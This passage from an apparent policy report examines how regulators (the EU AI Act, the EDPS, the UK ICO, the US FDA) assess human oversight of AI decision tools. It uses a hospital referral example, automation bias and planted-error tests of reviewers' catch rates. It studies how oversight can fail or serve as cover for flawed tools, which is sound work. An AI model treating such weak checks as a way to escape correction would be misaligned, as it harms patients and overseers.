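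The EDPS recommends injections only where they would not harm operators' performance or affect individuals. The hospital's test letters meet the second condition as long as the software deletes them before booking. For the sampling item, auditors would have to reread the letters as well, because the log does not show which confirmed labels were wrong.

The checklist has no pass mark, so an organisation can also tick the item on performance indicators even if its reviewers catch only 30% of errors. The EDPS offers the list to help organisations reflect and find gaps, and says it is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool".

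Staff may have formal authority to override a system but find it hard to use in practice. One item covers whether the job description explicitly mentions overriding the system. Poland's employment offices could have passed that item when they used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups from 2014 to 2019. Advisers had the authority to change the algorithm's choice, but the EDPS reports in its 2025 paper on oversight that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

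*Human review*, part of the AI audit toolkit from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls for reviewers with suitable qualifications, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior managers. Organisations should log every override with the reason for it, and have a test plan that sets out the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances.

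The accuracy targets apply to the AI system's outputs. If the hospital set a tolerance of 5% for wrong labels, its tool would pass with an error rate of 4%, and nobody would have measured whether clinicians caught any of those errors. The toolkit includes a more direct test of reviewers called "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. ICO lists this under options to consider, not among the ways to meet its expectations.

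The ICO also recognises that reviewers can make things worse, so it wants organisations to prevent them from introducing errors into the system's future decisions and to have a way to review or overturn what a "rogue" reviewer has done. This gives the hospital a reason to report the false rejection rate alongside the catch rate. Both regulators also ask about workload, which Article 14 leaves out. The hospital would find it hard to describe 180 letters an hour as a manageable caseload.

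### Independent review under US medical device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers human review when it decides whether software is a medical device. Congress has exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria: it must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, it must support health professionals with recommendations, and it must be intended to let them independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's non-binding guidance, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA issued it on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January.

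FDA recommends that suppliers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose, its users and the patients it is for, listing the information it needs, and describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. This helps a clinician who wants to check a recommendation, but it does not show that clinicians do so. On that point, FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases".

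FDA says that automation bias can cause errors of both commission and omission, and that it increases when people must act urgently because they have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary on the version of 6 January, objects that doctors routinely make urgent decisions and that the agency supports its concern with a single article from 2004. The later version cites the same article. Newer experiments confirm that doctors follow wrong advice, so the concern is better founded than the citation suggests. However, the best-known experiment, with 27 radiologists, did not test whether urgency makes the problem worse.

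The referral tool resembles one of FDA's examples, software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to conservative treatment or a surgical specialist. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for that software if it meets the other criteria and a professional reviews its recommendation. The same software for back pain after an accident would remain a device, because those patients may need immediate treatment.

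By this reasoning, the referral tool would probably not count as time-critical, since it chooses between waits of one month and twelve. But FDA excludes urgent software because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation, and that reason applies fully to a clinician with 20 seconds per letter. The test depends on the urgency of the software's intended task, not on how many cases are in the queue. In its examples of acceptable software, FDA assumes that the professional is "expected to have sufficient time and training". The supplier would have more trouble defending the two-line summary, because the agency wants the information most relevant to the decision to come first, and the clinician has to click to see the swollen joints.

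| Official text | Legal force | Evidence that oversight exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding once the high-risk duties apply | Instructions, awareness of automation bias, override and stop functions | Not specified |
| EDPS checklist | Voluntary self-assessment | Documented roles, training, accessible override | Error detection rate, injected anomalies, tests without the system |
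| ICO toolkit | Audit guidance | Override log, qualified reviewers, manageable caseload | Mystery shopping, as an option |
| FDA guidance | Non-binding interpretation of a statute | Plain description of purpose, inputs, algorithm and patient data | Usability testing "in some cases" |

None of the four sets a minimum catch rate.

### Cheap checklists and expensive tests

Regulators have practical reasons for preferring evidence on paper. Langer and colleagues describe a range of possible compliance tests, from a checklist to an experiment. With a checklist, an auditor might check whether somebody has told the reviewer about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. The auditor can do this quickly and in the same way for every company, but may end up certifying oversight that does not reduce risk. Adding items about the reviewer's skills, hours and working conditions does not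 solve the problem, because there is no natural limit to how many could be added.

Organisations can also test oversight by having reviewers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that need it. This shows whether oversight works, but it requires people who can design and interpret such studies. The results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues also point out that some errors have no agreed definition. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so an experimenter cannot plant an "unfair" recommendation and expect everyone to agree that it is unfair.

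Their position paper has no data on the resources either approach needs, which depend on the question being asked. Finding out which type of explanation generally helps reviewers takes many studies. A hospital has a much smaller task if it only wants to know whether its own clinicians catch wrong labels on its own screen. The planted-error test is short, but preparing the letters would take far longer, which is an obstacle for a small organisation. A supplier or a group of hospitals could share that work, although each hospital would still have to run the test under its own conditions.

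Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This is a sensible way to save money, but it would not have helped the woman with swollen joints, because the hospital's checklist gave a clear result. A better reason to require an experiment would be the reviewer's role in the design. If no other control would prevent serious harm, the hospital needs to know the reviewer's catch rate, even if its paperwork is in order.

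### Oversight as an excuse for a flawed tool

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. If that person cannot check it effectively, the rule gives the public a false sense of security.

The EDPS similarly worries that organisations will rely on human oversight to catch errors and skip thorough testing of the system itself. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. The supplier relied on doctors to catch such errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The US exemption creates a comparable incentive, because a supplier may avoid the requirements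 for medical devices by arguing that clinicians can review each recommendation.

One reply is to keep requiring oversight but make organisations prove that it works. Langer and colleagues, citing Green's article, describe tests that would show this empirically. Under such a rule, the hospital could not rely on its confirmation step until clinicians had passed a test with planted errors. If they failed, it would have to add other controls, limit what the tool does or stop using it. An organisation could no longer use the presence of a reviewer as an excuse without showing what share of errors reviewers catch.

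Good reviewers do not make a poor tool acceptable, and EDPS says that a system should stay out of use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The organisation also has to count the right errors. EDPS describes experiments on hiring and lending decisions, run by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a company wrote its own test, it could define an error as a decision that costs it money, and its staff might then score very well. A hospital short of early appointments could report an excellent catch rate for routine letters wrongly marked "urgent" and never test for urgent letters wrongly marked "routine".
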